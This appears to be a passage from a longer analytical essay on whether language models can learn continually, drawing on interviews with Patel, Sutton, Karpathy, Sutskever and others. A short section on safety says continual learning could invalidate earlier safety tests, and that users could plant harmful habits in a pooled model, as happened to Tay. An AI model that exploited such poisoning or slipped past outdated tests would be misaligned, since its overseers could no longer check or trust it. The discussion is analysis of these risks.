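In a June 2025 essay quoted in the newsletter Interconnects, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel complained that language models don't learn on the job. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated the results five out of ten. A human assistant who started at that level would improve over the following months, but Patel found no way to coach a model, and it was no better the next day.

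Sutton raised a more fundamental objection in Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*. He argued that language models learn what a person would say in a given situation, whereas an animal learns what will happen if it does something. An animal can correct itself when the result isn't what it expected. According to Sutton, a language model in conversation has no goal in the outside world and no way to determine whether its last remark was the right one, and an unexpected reply from the user will not change the model.

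Patel replied that models do change course within a session, for instance when one abandons a wrong approach to a mathematics problem. He also thought that models trained to solve such problems have the goal of getting them right. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because one can calculate the consequences of a step, whereas the consequences of an action in the physical world have to be learned from experience. A similar limit applies to the third premise of Argument A.

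They also disagreed about which animal to study. Sutton thought anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel pointed out that squirrels don't go to the moon, and cited Henrich's view that people learn complicated skills, such as hunting seals in the Arctic, by imitating their elders. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. For the purposes of Argument A the addition is large, because most of the tasks that set people apart depend on imitation.

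Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared models with people who never sleep. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, from October 2025, he described what a model has just read as its working memory, and what it learned in training as "a hazy recollection." People build up a working memory during the day, and he thinks sleep turns some of it into lasting changes in the brain, a step that language models lack.

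Patel put numbers on the difference. One version of Meta's Llama 3 has 70 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion fragments of text. At 16 bits for each weight, the storage available for each fragment is

70 × 10⁹ × 16 / (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.07 bits.

When the same model reads a prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes for each fragment, which is roughly 35 million times as much. (This compares storage and not understanding. A model might have a whole manual in its working memory and still misapply it.)

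Karpathy also suspected that models know too much. When he wrote a small chatbot program from scratch, he used his own method to keep eight chips in step, and the models helping him kept trying to replace it with the standard one. The following spring, models made a similar error when they mistook new ARC-AGI-3 games for Tetris. Karpathy guessed that fixing all the shortcomings would take about a decade, which he said was an intuition from some fifteen years in the field.

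Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people." He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, and people to a student who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Even if models could learn continually, a model that generalizes poorly would need far too much experience on each job.

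### Is more context enough?

Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, replied to Patel that companies can get the effect of continual learning without changing any weights. He argued that nobody had yet given a model all the documents, messages and past decisions that an experienced employee draws on. He thought a model with long enough context, a good memory system and more computing power would become indistinguishable from one that learned continually. For example, he cited an estimate that everything he had published in the newsletter came to about 500,000 tokens, which some models could already read at once. He expected better handling of context in 2026 and something that felt like rapid adaptation in 2027.

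Lambert compared Patel's demand to asking aircraft engineers to copy birds. Chollet asked Patel how learning on the fly differs from adapting to a new task, since the two sounded the same to him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that models could transform the economy without continual learning, according to Transformer's January 2026 overview, *Teaching AI to learn*.

Others thought the problem was real but close to a solution. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it looked. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, was more doubtful. He said that to learn as people do, a system would have to gather its own training data, work out what problem it was solving and add new knowledge without overwriting the old, and that nobody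 had demonstrated this.

Patel responded to Lambert's approach in August 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. He describes a student who tries to play the saxophone for the first time, writes down some advice and leaves. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone either, reads the advice, tries to play, and adds to it. Patel argues that however many students do this, no set of notes will let the last one play well at the first attempt.

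The saxophone example is persuasive for skills that people can't put into words. It is less clear how many jobs depend on such skills when a model does them, because a model can save more than advice. The agent that Frieder describes saved working programs between attempts, and a program can do part of the task instead of describing how to do it. Patel expects many workplace skills to be like playing the saxophone, while Lambert expects most of what matters to fit into text. A company could test these expectations by giving the same model the same job for several months, once with notes alone and once with changes to its weights.

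### What they have said since

Karpathy changed his mind about how capable AI agents are within a few months. In October 2025 he said that they "just don't work" as substitutes for an employee. By January 2026 he was programming mostly in English, as The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports, and thought agents had crossed a threshold of coherence in December. Willison (2026) quotes a similar verdict, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since."

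That reversal was about how useful agents are, and the released models he praised still had fixed weights. In Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), a spring interview, he still called language models ghosts, his word for minds that come from imitating human text rather than from evolution. In May he joined the Anthropic team that runs the first and longest stage of training, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

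In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel pointed out that AI companies were paying for artificial environments in which models could practise using a web browser or a spreadsheet. He argued that nobody would need to teach models such skills beforehand if they were about to learn on the job as people do. In his August essay, he still treats continual learning as something that does not yet work.

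Sutton has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In the 2026 interview he called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough but estimated that they amount to a fifth or a quarter of intelligence. He also said he knew of no program that learns a model and then plans with it. As stated, this is wrong, because MuZero did so in 2020. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built from abstractions the program discovers for itself, such as "take a flight", rather than models of what happens in the next instant.

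The ARC-AGI-3 results also bear on what Sutton said in 2025. Astra wrote programs to predict a game's patrols, which shows that a model can detect an unexpected event and act differently because of it, at least within a session and in a simple world. Sutton is still right that the experience doesn't change the model's weights.

### Continual learning in released models

Most released language models still have fixed weights. According to Transformer, what Claude remembers about a user comes from a separate database. Companies can also train a small set of extra weights for a customer without changing the main ones, which works for modest adjustments but not for large new skills.

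There are a few partial exceptions. Javed points to two models from Cursor, which makes programming tools. Cursor collects data from many users, then updates the weights in one large batch. This is a kind of continual learning, but the model learns what suits users as a whole, and a single user can't teach it anything specific. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes Engram, a start-up that aims to put a single team's knowledge into a model's weights.

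Cursor uses large batches because a network that trains on one new example can lose much of what it had learned. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Erden and Faltings explain that training on a new task rewards only success at that task, so it can overwrite weights that an older skill depended on.

Sutton calls the problem "totally curable." In ordinary training, the step size is often about the same for the whole network. He would give each weight its own step size and have the system learn those too. If two weights both have a gradient of 2, but one has a step size of 0.1 and the other 0.0001, the first changes by 0.2 and the second by only 0.0002, so whatever depends on the second is nearly untouched. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, because a network gradually loses the variety it started with.

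Sutton and his colleagues have published the second part of this method in *Nature*, but nobody has shown that the combination works in a language model of commercial size. Javed says it can't simply be applied to an existing model, which would have to be retrained from the start. Google has tested another approach, in which some weights change quickly and others slowly, on models with up to 1.3 billion weights. A roboticist quoted in *Transformer* thinks these approaches are far from useful for more than toy tasks.

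### What would happen to safety tests

People who disagree about how soon continual learning will come largely agree that it would make AI systems harder to predict. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote by the AI researcher Stephanie Chan, points out that many methods of evaluating and aligning models assume a single, unchanging model. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said that if models keep learning after release, earlier safety tests may no longer be valid (premise B4).

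Patel concludes that if a company updates its model every day from millions of sessions, regulators will have no point between training and release at which to test a finished product. He would prefer inspections every month or quarter. He also asks how a company that pools what its model learns from all its users could stop some of them from planting harmful habits in it. Such habits would be a more permanent version of what happened to Tay.

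He also expects AI systems to become more varied. Today's few leading models resemble each other because they trained on much the same text. Systems that learned from different workplaces would become less alike, so testing one would be less informative about the others. Javed makes the related argument that two systems of the same size can't fully model each other because each is as complicated as the other. That rules out complete prediction, but the partial predictions people usually want are still possible.

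Sutton sees the danger too. He says a language model's knowledge stays correct because people check it after training and then freeze it. A mind that is always changing needs another way to stay coherent and not drift "into crazy land," and he describes building one as Oak Lab's biggest ambition.

### Surveys of researchers

The best-known poll on the first question comes from a March 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The panel asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% said it was unlikely or very unlikely. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical.

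They also answered a year before anyone could try ARC-AGI-3. The models' later success on it doesn't show that the majority was wrong, since the ARC Prize Foundation itself doesn't call Astra AGI. The poll's wording also makes it hard to check against events. The models of 2026 are larger than those of 2024, but they were also trained with much more reinforcement learning and run in harnesses that preserve their reasoning. One respondent might count these changes as scaling up current approaches and another as a new approach.

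An earlier survey, run by Katja Grace and colleagues in late 2023, comes closer to the second question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the answers of 2,778 participants who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. About 69% of those asked thought it likely or very likely that the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would frequently behave in ways that surprise people, and about 82% thought it likely or very likely that these systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Only about 20% thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

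These answers show that most of the researchers expected surprises, but not that they blamed learning rather than, say, superior skill.

### Words and facts

Some of these disagreements are about what words mean. LeCun and Chollet both value the ability to pick up new skills, and differ mainly over whether to call it general. Sutton tends to reserve "learning" for changes that last, so he can say that a released model doesn't learn, while Lambert counts anything that makes the system better at its work as learning.

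Other disagreements would remain. Sutskever and the optimists about scale disagree about how much experience a model needs compared with a person, which researchers can measure. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed fewer actions than people did, which counts against Sutskever's view for simple games, though Astra had far more training. Patel and Lambert disagree about whether a model's notes can replace changes to its weights over months of real work. Belrose and Pope expect that access to a network's internals will let developers predict what it does, and Erden and Faltings doubt it. To settle that, researchers would have to use a model's internal activity to predict its behaviour in a setting new to it, and record the prediction before anyone had seen the behaviour.
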